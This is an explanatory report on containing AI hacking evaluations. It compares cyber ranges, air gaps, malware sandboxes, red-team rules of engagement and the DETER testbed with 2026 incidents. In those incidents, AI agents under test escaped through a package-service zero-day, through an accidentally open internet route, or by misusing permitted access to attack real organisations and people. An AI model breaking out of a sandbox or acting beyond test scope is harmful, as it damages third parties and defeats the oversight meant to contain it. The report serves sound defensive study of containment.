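# Cyber ranges and air gaps as models for containing AI offensive-capability tests

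## Why AI hacking tests need containment

An offensive evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on new models, as do private testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They usually test an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a command line to work towards a goal over many steps. Evaluators give the agent practice systems to attack, and they often switch off the filters that would stop the public from hacking with the same model. They then depend on containment, the arrangements that keep the attack from reaching other people's systems.

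In 2026 containment failed several times, and agents under test reached real organisations and people. The problem of doing something dangerous on a computer without letting it spread is much older than AI agents. Armed forces train on closed practice networks, operators keep sensitive systems off the internet, malware analysts run hostile programs to watch them, and companies hire people to attack their defences.

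### One task, from prompt to score

The simplest offensive evaluation is a capture-the-flag task, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". People have competed at such tasks for years. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) turned 40 tasks from four of these competitions into a test for AI models. One task, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

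A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it begins with a prompt. For MOTP, the prompt gives the agent the name of a server, the goal of capturing the flag there, and a list of files it may inspect. The files contain the source code of a small website with a login page. The agent executes commands inside a container, a walled-off Linux system, and the target website runs in another container on the same private network. The agent's copy of the code contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to get the real one from the target.

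The agent then works in a loop. The model reads its memory, which holds the prompt and the last three exchanges, and writes a response that includes a command. The software around the model runs the command and adds the output to memory for the next turn. On MOTP, a successful agent reads the code and notices that one file exposes a username and password. It also finds a programming mistake in the one-time password check, sends the target a request that exploits both errors, and gets the flag back. The agent submits the flag, and a program compares it with the stored answer and gives a score of 1 or 0. The run leaves a transcript, which records the agent's written reasoning and its actions.

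Evaluators still score the test in much the same way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a 39-task version, allowed three submissions per task, and averaged three independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions for partial credit, but the main score depends only on the flag, so an agent that finds a route the designer never thought of gets full marks. This is mostly an advantage when measuring hacking ability, since real attackers improvise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise describes its capture-the-flag tests as open-ended, with no prescribed method. However, this scoring does not discourage an agent from looking for the flag in the wrong place.

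Containment hardly mattered in 2024, when the best models that Zhang and colleagues tested could, without hints, solve only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. By spring 2026, UK AISI was testing models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Runs have also become long. Anthropic found that the runs in which its models attacked real systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

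Hacking tests carry a particular risk, even compared with other tests of capable agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons: the tests favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests covered 141,006 runs. A behaviour that occurred once in every ten thousand runs would occur about fourteen times in that many.

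### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Before releasing a model, developers usually add a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous hacking requests or actions as they happen. If the filter is on during a test, an agent attempting MOTP might never get to send its attack to the target, and its score of zero would reflect the filter, not the model's ability. OpenAI (2026) runs its exploitation tests without the classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities", and UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a similar reason. Developers need this estimate before release because it determines how strong the safeguards have to be.

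A model's unfiltered ability matters even if the public only uses the filtered version, partly because some people use models with fewer filters. Anthropic, for example, gives certain early-access partners reduced safeguards for defensive security work. Filters also may not last. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor pointed to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and whose guardrails are easier to remove permanently. Stamos expected many criminal and state-backed groups to have comparable hacking ability within months. Testing a model without filters gives defenders some warning of that.

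"Safeguards off" can refer to several setups, so the same containment can hold quite different agents. The Anthropic models that attacked real companies ran without classifiers but had kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack this training. The models in OpenAI's July incident ran without production classifiers and also had a reduced tendency to refuse hacking work.

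In either case the evaluator has removed something that would have protected outsiders. Anthropic accepts that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*).

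This is a good argument against relying on the environment alone, but a weaker one for leaving the classifiers on, because a filter can block attempts to leave the test without blocking hacking. By the end of August Anthropic had deployed such a filter, which checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access but does not interfere with the hacking of practice targets. It probably still makes the measurement somewhat less accurate, since mistaking a legitimate attack for an escape will lower the score.

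### Four older practices and what each contains

A cyber range is a network of practice systems built so that people can carry out attacks without touching real systems. The *cyber range* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a safe environment for hands-on, realistic training. Ranges are also used for testing equipment and rehearsing missions, both of which the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists as purposes of the US military's ranges. The person being contained is typically a trainee, who may mishandle dangerous tools but has no particular reason to leave the exercise.

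An AI agent on a cyber range has much the same assignment as a human trainee, but far less information to draw on when something looks odd. The trainee walked into a building, met the instructors and can ask them questions, while the agent has only its prompt and the output of its own commands. Ranges commonly include realistic details, so, as Anthropic points out, a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that the target lies outside the simulation. The realism that makes for good training can therefore make it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the range.

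An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, so that data crosses only by deliberate transfer. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk between them. An air gap contains flows of data, such as secrets going out or hostile code coming in. This suits AI agents in one respect, since an agent can act on distant computers only by sending them data. But the model usually runs outside the isolated environment. In the sandboxes that OpenAI describes, a cloud-hosted virtual machine, closed off from other systems, carries out the model's chosen actions. The machine's output goes to the model, and the model's commands come back, automatically. Shirey's definition excludes any automated connection, so a test with this layout has no air gap in the strict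 sense, however well the other routes are closed. To get one, an evaluator would have to run the model inside the boundary as well.

Malware laboratories contain hostile programs mainly by using a kind of sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program or agent away from everything outside it. One definition in NIST's *Sandbox* refers to "potentially malicious software", which may use only the resources it is authorised to use. Analysts run such software in a malware sandbox to observe its most harmful behaviour, and evaluators remove classifiers for a closely related reason. A conventional malicious program follows instructions its author wrote beforehand, but an agent composes each command after reading the result of the last one, and it can treat the sandbox as another obstacle to work around.

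Malware analysts also assume that the code they study is hostile. AI evaluators have had less reason to assume this of models, because developers train models to behave well, but it is the safer assumption when designing containment. UK AISI now holds that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to leave its boundaries alone.

A red team is a group of people authorised to attack an organisation in order to test its defences. According to NIST's *red team* definition, the aim is to improve security by demonstrating the effects of successful attacks, and the work takes place in an operational environment. The team therefore works among real systems, and isolating the exercise from them would defeat its purpose. The main form of containment is an agreement called the rules of engagement, which sets the systems and actions the test may involve (its scope), as well as its limits,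 contacts and stopping conditions.

This comparison is the closest of the four to the agent's actual task, which is to improvise an attack within the limits of a permission. But a red-team member has read the agreement, can call the client when a server seems to belong to someone else, and may lose their job or face prosecution for continuing anyway. An agent has whatever scope the evaluator wrote into the prompt, and sometimes the evaluator wrote none. None of the prompts in the incidents that Anthropic examined stated which systems were in scope.

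### What containment has to do

An agent in a hacking test has to be able to attack things, so containment cannot block every attack. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from CrowdStrike, a security company that runs such experiments, defines containment as preventing actions that are not intended or appropriate for the agent's task, and notes that some breakouts and data thefts may be part of that task. Containment involves five jobs: separating the test environment from other systems, limiting what crosses between them, observing the agent, stopping it when necessary, and cleaning up afterward.

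Separation puts the agent and its targets on machines with no route to other systems. An evaluator can isolate the agent from the evaluator's internal systems, from the rest of the world, or from both. UK AISI ran agents in virtual machines that were isolated from the institute's other infrastructure but could reach the public internet, which protected the institute much better than it protected third parties.

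Few tests can block all traffic across the sandbox boundary. The agent needs its connection to the model, and it often needs to install software. An evaluator may therefore provide a package service, an internal server that fetches and stores public software so that isolated machines can install it. Some evaluators go further and allow general outbound access, which lets systems inside the boundary send traffic to systems outside it. An agent can try to exploit any of these permissions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow only the connection to the model by default, and to keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox.

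Evaluators can read transcripts after a run or watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during it. Transcripts reveal a breach only after it has happened, so stopping one requires live observation. Anthropic's guidance calls for a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise, alerts a person when the agent goes outside it, and ends the run.

Cleaning up after a test returns everything to a known state, so nothing carries over to the next one. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* describes how the US range's staff wipe all the equipment after an event, even one involving live malware. They can do this because the range provided the equipment. Anything an agent leaves on someone else's server will stay there until the server's owner or operator agrees to remove it.

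### Three kinds of containment break

A containment break occurs when tested activity affects systems or people outside the test's scope, whatever the cause. The breaks of 2026 fall into three kinds.

Agents sometimes get past a barrier by exploiting a flaw. OpenAI disclosed that its models escaped an isolated test in July 2026 through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker when it is first exploited) in a package service.

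In some cases, the agent leaves the test environment through an opening nobody knew about. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both reported that agents in tests built by the security firm Irregular attacked real companies after a configuration mistake gave them internet access.

An agent can also use permitted access beyond the scope of the test. UK AISI found that some of the agents it had deliberately given open internet access used it to target real people and organisations.

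The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. A careful check of the configuration before each run would have found Irregular's open connection, but it would not reveal an unknown flaw in a correctly configured server. Stronger sandbox software helps against flaws but does nothing about a route that is already open. When an agent misuses permitted access, no technical barrier has failed, so the remedy has to be narrower permissions, clearer scope or live monitoring. The human version of this last case has an old name in computer security, "inside attack", which Shirey defines as the use of authorised access in a way that the party who granted it did not approve.

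These categories describe the state of the boundary rather than the agent's motives, which is an advantage because judgements about motive have proved unstable. In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its account of the boundary, an internet connection left open by mistake, did not change. Some cases are still hard to classify. OpenAI had permitted its agents to use the package service, so that break partly resembles the misuse of open internet access. It counts as a defeated barrier because the permission covered installing software, and the agents had to exploit a flaw in the service to do anything more.

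## How cyber ranges separate an exercise from real networks

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began the US National Cyber Range, which the Test Resource Management Center now runs as a complex of several sites. Rosenstein and Corvese write in *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* that one of DARPA's goals was to run experiments at different security levels at the same time. The staff therefore have to isolate each experiment from the others as well as from the internet.

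Much of the range's work is secret, but two public documents together cover most stages of a military event. Rosenstein and Corvese describe how a prototype of the range built experiments and kept them separate from each other. The National Security Agency's (NSA) rules for a 2017 exercise, held on a different network, explain how people run such an event once it has been built.

### Designing and building an event

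An event starts with a customer, such as a unit that wants to rehearse a mission or an office that wants to know whether a new system can withstand attack. Range staff then plan, design, run and report on the event, as Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* describes for one location. In *National Cyber Ranges*, Ward reports that half of the Charleston facility is for planning and the other half is a secure area for running events.

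Planning an exercise can take far longer than running it. In the NSA's exercise, students at military academies built networks and defended them against the agency's own experts. NSA's *CDX 2017 Exercise Directive* (2017) schedules planning meetings from October 2016 to January 2017 and a mock exercise in March, before three days of attacks in April. By then the planners had ruled out some activities. For example, the attackers could not flood a network with traffic. The schools were connected over the public internet, so a flood might have disrupted more than its intended target.

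The next step is to build the network. For DARPA's prototype, a team led by Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory gave each experiment its own physical machines. Control software connected the machines through a layer-1 switch, which makes and breaks physical connections much as an old telephone switchboard did. (Lockheed Martin built the range that went into service, so its details may differ.) On an ordinary shared network, the machines are already wired together, and software rules decide which messages may pass. A layer-1 switch leaves no connected wire between two experiments, so a hostile program can't cross from one to the other by getting around such rules.

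However, a computer sets the switch, so a wrong command could still join two experiments. The designers therefore divided control among three components so that none could start, plan and execute a change alone. The first received requests. If a request would change the connections, the second used a fixed template to turn it into a list of steps, and the third carried out the steps in order. The templates included the isolation checks, and the system accepted only requests for whole tasks, such as creating an experiment, so nobody could skip the checks by asking for a single connection.

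The prototype checked isolation before an experiment started and again whenever its connections changed. A single check before the start is weaker because it goes out of date as soon as someone alters the network.

The NSA's timetable includes a final connectivity test three days before the exercise, which establishes that systems can reach what they should, but it lists no separate test that they cannot reach anything else. The second kind of test is easier to neglect because an unwanted connection inconveniences nobody, whereas a student whose email fails will complain. The mistake in Irregular's AI tests was similarly easy to miss, since the practice targets could work perfectly well while the internet was also reachable.

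### Running the exercise and wiping the machines

During the NSA's exercise, a control staff called the White Cell supervised the attackers and the student teams defending their networks. It gave each student team a liaison who could make urgent decisions on the spot, and it could order the attackers to stop attacking any team or network. The attackers signed rules of engagement beforehand. Another group played ordinary users, who opened attachments and browsed the web, so that the students could not protect their networks by shutting everything off.

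The exercise had less supervision at night. The students and liaisons had to leave at 22:00, but the networks kept running and the attackers could continue. The rules banned denial-of-service attacks, which slow or stop a system, from 20:00 until 09:00. This limited disruption overnight, when fewer people were there to deal with it. Overnight AI hacking runs raise the same staffing problem.

The users needed somewhere to browse, so the organisers built SIMNET, a simulated internet with its own directory of website names. This directory determined where every name in the exercise led, so a request for a website went to an exercise machine. The machines also used private network addresses, and routers on the public internet do not forward traffic to those addresses.

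For scoring, the organisers put unique digital tokens on the students' machines to represent confidential information. An attacker who read a token submitted it as proof, much as a player submits a flag. The scoring software was on the same network as the targets, so the rules protected it with an immediate ban for any attacker who altered its other files. Many capture-the-flag tests for AI agents have no equivalent penalty. The leader of the attackers also had ten days after the exercise to submit a detailed report on the compromises, which the organisers could compare with the automatic scores.

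Staff at the National Cyber Range wipe the equipment because network barriers cannot stop a secret file or hostile program left on a disk from reaching the next customer to use that machine. In the Johns Hopkins prototype, a machine that left an experiment had to pass through a "resetting" stage before it became available again. The designers assumed that every experiment had been compromised, so they also destroyed the software that managed it from inside and gave the next experiment a fresh copy.

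The NSA could not rely on the same method everywhere, because some schools built their networks on their own equipment. It instead treats any device that has been exposed to exercise traffic as potentially compromised and forbids connecting it to the internet afterwards. This rule takes much less work than wiping a whole range, but it works only as long as the devices' owners remember and obey it.

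### Several secrecy levels and several sites

A public briefing by Christensen describes four independent testbeds at different classification levels within the National Cyber Range, and lists separating the levels and wiping the machines among the hard problems that DARPA had set. Part of the solution is physical, and Eglin has segregated event rooms inside its secure area for programmes whose details only a restricted group may know. The harder part is that one management system has to serve all the experiments, so it could connect them.

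In the prototype, each experiment could reach the management system only through its own cross-domain guard, a device that passes approved kinds of messages between networks of different security levels. The guard discarded nonsensical requests, and the planning component rejected well-formed requests that would have broken isolation. If one experiment flooded the system with valid requests, the system could serve experiments that sent fewer requests first.

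Like a guard, the package service in OpenAI's July incident served isolated machines while also having a connection beyond them. Its task was probably harder, because a guard has to handle only a short list of requests, while a package service has to handle a great variety of public software.

Rosenstein and Corvese acknowledge that their design could not prevent range staff with enough access from causing a data leak. Checks across the experiments would have detected the leak, but people who could alter the systems could also have altered the logs.

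CR14, a foundation that the Estonian Ministry of Defence set up, offers separate ranges for the Estonian public sector, NATO members, private companies and classified work, according to e-Estonia's *Cyber Range & Exercises*. Some of these ranges may share machines, because CR14 says that the national range's infrastructure has served as the basis for NATO's since 2014.

NATO's exercises are separated from real networks largely because the organisers supply the targets. In iTnews' *NATO conducts annual cyber defence exercise* (2013), a spokesperson said the organisers of Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which national teams defend networks under attack, built the systems themselves, so all the activity took place in a simulated environment. The job has since become large enough to need its own team. U.S. Army's *2d TSB Cybersecurity Division at the forefront* describes a "green team"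 that configures and manages more than 4,000 virtual machines and leaves attack and defence to others. This division of labour helps containment because the people responsible for the boundary are not also trying to win.

Cyber ranges are beginning to host AI agents as well as people. In November 2026, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought agents into Crossed Swords, its offensive operations exercise (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

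A range can also extend over many sites. *DoD IA Range Overview* (Letteer, 2013) describes another US defence range as isolated but able to connect to other environments "of similar purpose". "Isolated" here means separated from working networks, and the boundary surrounds all the connected ranges together. The Test Resource Management Center links its sites through a dedicated network that carries several security levels independently. Eglin can use that network, or a second one for military ranges, to include people and equipment at other locations.

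The NSA's exercise used a cheaper arrangement, connecting its sites over the public internet through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic and carries it between fixed points as if over a private line. The directive requires that exercise traffic be "completely insulated from non-exercise systems". But each school that built its own network had to correctly configure a router that faced both the exercise and the internet. A mistake at one site could have exposed the rest, so each site added to a linked range is another place where a configuration mistake can open the boundary.

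### The two-constraint method at DETER

The ranges described so far are built to contain an experiment that might do anything. Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues (2008), in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, argued that this was too restrictive for research. They were working on DETER, a testbed of some 370 machines at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley, which security researchers could reserve through a website. Some researchers wanted to run live malware or disruptive attacks, and others needed a connection to the real internet.

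Complete isolation rules out the last group of experiments and makes the others hard to set up and observe. Wroclawski and colleagues also thought isolation was less dependable than it looks, because unnoticed paths, faulty equipment and design mistakes can defeat it.

Their alternative divides the job of limiting harm between the researcher and the testbed's operator. The researcher accepts experiment constraints, which limit what the experiment does and are chosen so as not to spoil the result. The operator adds testbed constraints, which limit what the facility lets through. The paper writes the combination as C = T2(T1()), where T1 is the experiment's constraints and T2 is the testbed's. If nothing limits the experiment, the operator has to assume the worst and block everything. Each dependable limit on the experiment allows the operator to make the testbed somewhat more open.

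The paper's example is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, with no other function. The researcher designs it to delete itself unless it receives a "heartbeat", a message from one particular machine, every 30 seconds. The testbed stops the heartbeat from travelling outside, so a copy that escapes won't receive it and will delete itself.

A fast worm could still spread widely in 30 seconds. If every copy made another copy each second, and there were enough machines to infect, one escaped copy could become 2^30, or about a billion, before the first one expired. The researcher therefore also limits each copy to one message after each heartbeat. An escaped copy never receives a heartbeat, so it cannot send anything. With 50 infected machines inside the testbed, at most 50 copies can escape per heartbeat, and each expires within 30 seconds without reproducing.

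Neither party's limits would contain the worm alone. Blocking the heartbeat does not stop the worm's own traffic, and the self-deletion is useless if the heartbeat can reach the worm outside. If two ordinary walls stand one behind the other, either can fail and the other still holds. The DETER approach lacks that redundancy because its guarantee depends on both limits, but each limit can be simple enough to check thoroughly.

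Under DETER's planned monitoring, if an experiment broke one of its own constraints, the response would range from an email to ending the experiment. If a testbed constraint failed, which should never happen, DETER would shut down the whole testbed. DETER also planned more usual barriers, including a separate virtual network for each experiment and a firewall and recording equipment on any outside connection.

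Restricting an experiment also restricts what it can show, and the method requires the researcher to consider this. The limit of one message per heartbeat is harmless in a study of how a worm picks its next target, but it ruins a study of how fast the worm spreads. To study speed, the researcher could instead remove that limit and confine the worm to addresses that the public internet does not carry, but this would rule out studying how it chooses targets on a large scale.

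The method also requires some reason to think that the experiment will respect its limits, and Wroclawski and colleagues list four. The first is the researcher's own belief that it will, which they consider adequate only for very low risks unless the testbed is also monitoring. The second is that an automatic tool built the limit into the code. The third is that someone verified the code from outside, by hand or with software. The fourth is that something outside the experiment enforces the limit, such as a wrapper that restricts what the program can send.

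An AI agent is hard to fit into this scheme. A worm's code can be read in advance, but nobody can yet verify from a model's internal numbers that it will stay within a test's scope. An evaluator who relies on safety training and an instruction in the prompt is therefore closer to believing that the model will stay in scope than to verifying it. A cyber classifier enforces a limit, but evaluators remove it, and by DETER's logic the test environment should then become stricter to compensate. Anthropic's filter against escape attempts is closer to what the DETER group had in mind, because it enforces a limit chosen to leave the result mostly intact.

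The paper describes a system still under construction and gives no figures for how often the constraints held in practice. Its contribution is the reasoning that an evaluator must state the limits on both the agent and the environment before relaxing either set.

### Commercial and teaching ranges

Many ranges are moving to cloud-based infrastructure, according to IBM's *What is a cyber range?*. The machines and the network between them are then software running in a data centre, and most people who train on a range never see a secure facility with its own switches. An instructor can create a network for each class and delete it afterwards, which makes resetting easy. But the boundary with real networks also depends on settings and on the cloud provider keeping its customers apart.

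U.S. Cyber Range's *Range Platform*, which serves high-school and college courses, offers "isolated virtual networks" that students use through a browser tab. An advantage over the NSA's exercise is that the student's computer only displays the screen of a machine on the range and does not have to join the range's network, so the student can keep using it for ordinary work. Cloud Range (2025), a commercial supplier, described the setting for a two-week exercise with the Nebraska National Guard as a "closed, unclassified virtual environment".

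These are the operators' own claims. *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (2013), an Australian defence review, says that a range should be isolated from other networks to contain malicious activity, but this doesn't show whether a particular range is isolated. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) found that commercial ranges had received little rigorous study, that their design rested on experience and rules of thumb, and that customers had to accept what vendors offered. The National Cyber Range, at least, needs outside authorisation to operate, which the US intelligence community grants.

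The weakness matters more for a capable AI agent with its safeguards off than for a class of beginners. Anthropic and OpenAI were in the position of customers when they used tests that Irregular had built. A description of the network as closed doesn't show what was tested, who tested it, or whether anyone repeated the test after the last change to the network, so a customer can ask for evidence of each.

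### What the public record of failures contains

Public accounts of an attack leaking from a purpose-built cyber range are very hard to find. The nearest well-documented case took place on a working military base. In April 2010, a communications squadron at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam sent airmen a fake email about casting for the film *Transformers 3* to see whether they would give personal information to a stranger. Many did, and some forwarded the message outside the base, according to Stars and Stripes' *Military exercise goes phishing for movie extras*. The Air Force had to explain that the casting call was fake and expressed regret for confusing the public, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Air Force base on Guam runs phishing scam* (2010).

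The exercise on Guam used real people's email, and those people passed the message on because they believed it. A proper range would have prevented this by having staff or software play the users, as the NSA did. Because no technical barrier failed, the case provides little evidence about how well ranges contain exercises, but it illustrates how an exercise can spread through people who do not know it is one.

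The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that ranges are safe. Military operators have reasons to keep a leak secret, and commercial operators could lose customers by disclosing one. The Guam episode was disclosed because the public was already talking about it. An outside organisation that received stray attack traffic might also mistake it for one of the attacks that arrive from the internet every day, because nothing would connect it to an exercise.

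The lack of press reports is weak evidence that no leaks occurred. Suppose there had been five leaks, each with a one in ten chance of reaching the press. The chance that none of them did would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so there would more likely than not be no reports. These numbers are invented, but a better estimate would need figures that operators do not generally publish, such as how many events they have run and how often they searched the records afterwards for traffic that left the range. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests is an example of such a search.

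Even a record of no escapes would apply mainly to human trainees and conventional malware, whereas an AI agent looking for a flag may test the range's outer boundary for hours.

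## Air gaps and the transfers that still cross them

A cyber range usually has a device or software at its edge that filters traffic, and an attacker can probe that filter for weaknesses. With an air gap, there is no such filter to probe. Shirey's glossary defines an air gap by two conditions: the two systems are not physically connected, and data moves between them only by hand, under a person's control. The safety of an air-gapped system therefore depends largely on what people carry in and out.

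### What counts as an air gap

A firewall filters traffic on a live connection. A virtual network shares switches and cables with its neighbours, and switch settings keep the traffic apart. In either case, a wrong setting or a software flaw can open a path that already exists physically. OPSWAT, which sells security products, likewise distinguishes boundaries defined in software from an air gap, which removes the connection entirely. The gap has to cover radio as well as cables, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, since a laptop with its cable unplugged may still join a wireless network.

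A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no fibre running back, so no software mistake can send data the wrong way. A diode enforces one-way flow more reliably than a firewall, but it fails both of Shirey's conditions for an air gap because it is a physical connection and works automatically. The layer-1 switch in the Johns Hopkins range is harder to classify because it left experiments physically unconnected but was controlled by a computer.

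Vendors use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and describes the last two as easier to keep up to date but less secure. By Shirey's definition, a boundary that exists only in software is not an air gap, so a customer who buys an "air-gapped" service has to ask which kind it is.

An air gap can also surround a very large network. The US Defense and State departments send classified material over SIPRNet, which is separate from the internet but has users all over the world. Data can cross the gap at any SIPRNet computer that accepts a USB drive.

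### Why isolated systems still need transfers

Software on an isolated machine goes out of date unless someone brings in updates, which IBM notes is laborious when the machine is physically isolated. Isolated machines therefore tend to keep flaws that updates have already fixed on connected ones. Maintaining industrial equipment also requires transfers. The controllers that run pumps or centrifuges get their instructions from Windows computers that are often not connected to any network, so someone has to bring new instructions to those computers.

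Most transfers across air gaps happen because people need the data. US officers in Iraq and Afghanistan used thumb drives to download combat imagery and share reports. Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network and brings in outside data on portable storage when it has to, for example during disaster relief. Even if an AI test ran entirely behind an air gap, people would need to carry software in and transcripts out.

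### agent.btz on the US military's classified networks

In June 2008 a malicious program that had been on the internet for months turned up on a NATO government's military computers. The Finnish security firm F-Secure analysed it and named it agent.btz. In October NSA analysts found it on SIPRNet and on a second network that carries top-secret information. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, based this account on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. An infected computer copied the program onto any thumb drive plugged into it, and the drive then infected other computers.

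Officials have given different accounts of how it got in. Lynn (2010), then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that someone had inserted an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. At the Council on Foreign Relations event recorded in *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn added that the drive was being used to move data from unclassified to classified networks. Nakashima's sources were less certain, but thought somebody in Afghanistan, where most of the infections were, had probably used a drive in an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

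Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* also casts doubt on whether anyone aimed the program at the Pentagon. This matters for containment because the program was already circulating widely. If the café story is right, an employee doing ordinary work carried it across the air gap on a drive that had been in an infected computer, and no spy had to plan the crossing.

The air gap probably limited the harm from agent.btz, though it did not keep the program out. To steal anything, agent.btz had to contact an outside computer for instructions on which files to take. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that it got through or that secret documents reached an enemy. An analyst detected the program by noticing its attempts to send signals out, which should not have been happening on a closed network. The NSA could not tell how long it had been there.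 Cleaning up required taking computers offline one by one and reformatting their drives, and new infections did not taper off until early 2009.

### Stuxnet, into Natanz and out again

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged the controllers at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported that it belonged to an American programme code-named Olympic Games. The security company Symantec analysed the worm and, in its *Stuxnet Dossier*, gave a reconstruction of the attack that it labelled as speculation. Its analysts thought the worm had probably spread through an organisation's internal network before a removable drive carried it to a computer that was never connected to an untrusted network.

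The attackers could not count on reaching that last computer from outside, so they put everything the sabotage required into the worm itself. This is the main difference from agent.btz, which depended on outside instructions and so could be hampered by cutting them off. Doing so does very little against a program that already contains its instructions.

A security firm first reported the worm publicly in June 2010, but the earliest infection Symantec could date was in June 2009. Symantec later identified an older, less aggressive version that was already circulating by November 2007. That version spread only through infected engineering project files, which engineers would have had good reason to share.

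Stuxnet then infected many computers that its makers had no interest in. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, and infected addresses in more than 155 countries. The count leaves out isolated machines because it covers only those that could contact the worm's control servers. Most owners saw only fairly mild effects, because the worm altered controllers only where it recognised a particular industrial set-up. Symantec still described the spread as collateral damage.

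There are two accounts of how the worm escaped. Sanger blamed a programming error, and said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the worm moved to an engineer's computer at the plant and that the engineer later went online. Symantec based its account on the worm itself, because every copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, its analysts traced 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and concluded that the worm had left those organisations through their work with partners.

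Sanger relied on what participants in the programme said. Symantec's evidence is more direct, though it covers only about an eighth of the known infections. The two accounts are compatible if some copies passed through Natanz on the way out. In both, the worm travelled through ordinary work, either on an engineer's computer or between business partners.

The worm's makers tried to limit its spread by having each copy on a USB drive delete itself after infecting three computers. The DETER researchers would have called this an experiment constraint, but it was far too loose to contain the worm. If each infected computer passed it to just one drive, and each drive to three new computers, the eleventh generation alone would include 3^11, or about 177,000, computers. There was also no second constraint at the boundary to compensate. As Sanger told WGBH, "The worm did not detect that its environment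 had changed." An AI agent that mistakes a real company for part of its exercise is in a similar position, although it can at least reason about signs that the company is real.

### Seventeen attack frameworks and some newer cases

The security company ESET (2021) compared all publicly known malicious frameworks, or sets of programs that work together, built to reach air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over 15 years, including agent.btz. Four came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows systems and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All were for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage.

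ESET divides these malware frameworks into two groups. Most are "connected" frameworks, which an attacker runs remotely by first infecting an online computer in the target organisation. Staff then carry the malicious code across the air gap on drives they use on both sides. The rarer "offline" frameworks have no online part, and all signs indicate that an operator or collaborator on site brings the drive. About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so the attacker could not send them new commands once they were inside. Several were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

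Academic researchers have repeatedly shown that data can also leave an isolated computer through unintended physical signals, but ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such a method.

Later cases are similar. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, and a European government organisation from May 2022 to March 2024. The group built two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems within five years, which ESET considered unusual given the skill involved. The public account of the first attack came about five years later.

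A less sophisticated case involved an infected USB drive at the Japanese army's regional headquarters in Itami. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026), an article for a Japanese security news site, summarises the findings the army published in September 2026. A member of the army had brought the drive in, against the rules. The headquarters entered it in its equipment register during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake, and from April 2024 staff used it on systems that included some isolated from the internet. They found the malware in February 2025, about ten months later. The defence ministry described it as an old-fashioned program that only copied itself, and said it had found no leak and no spread to other systems.

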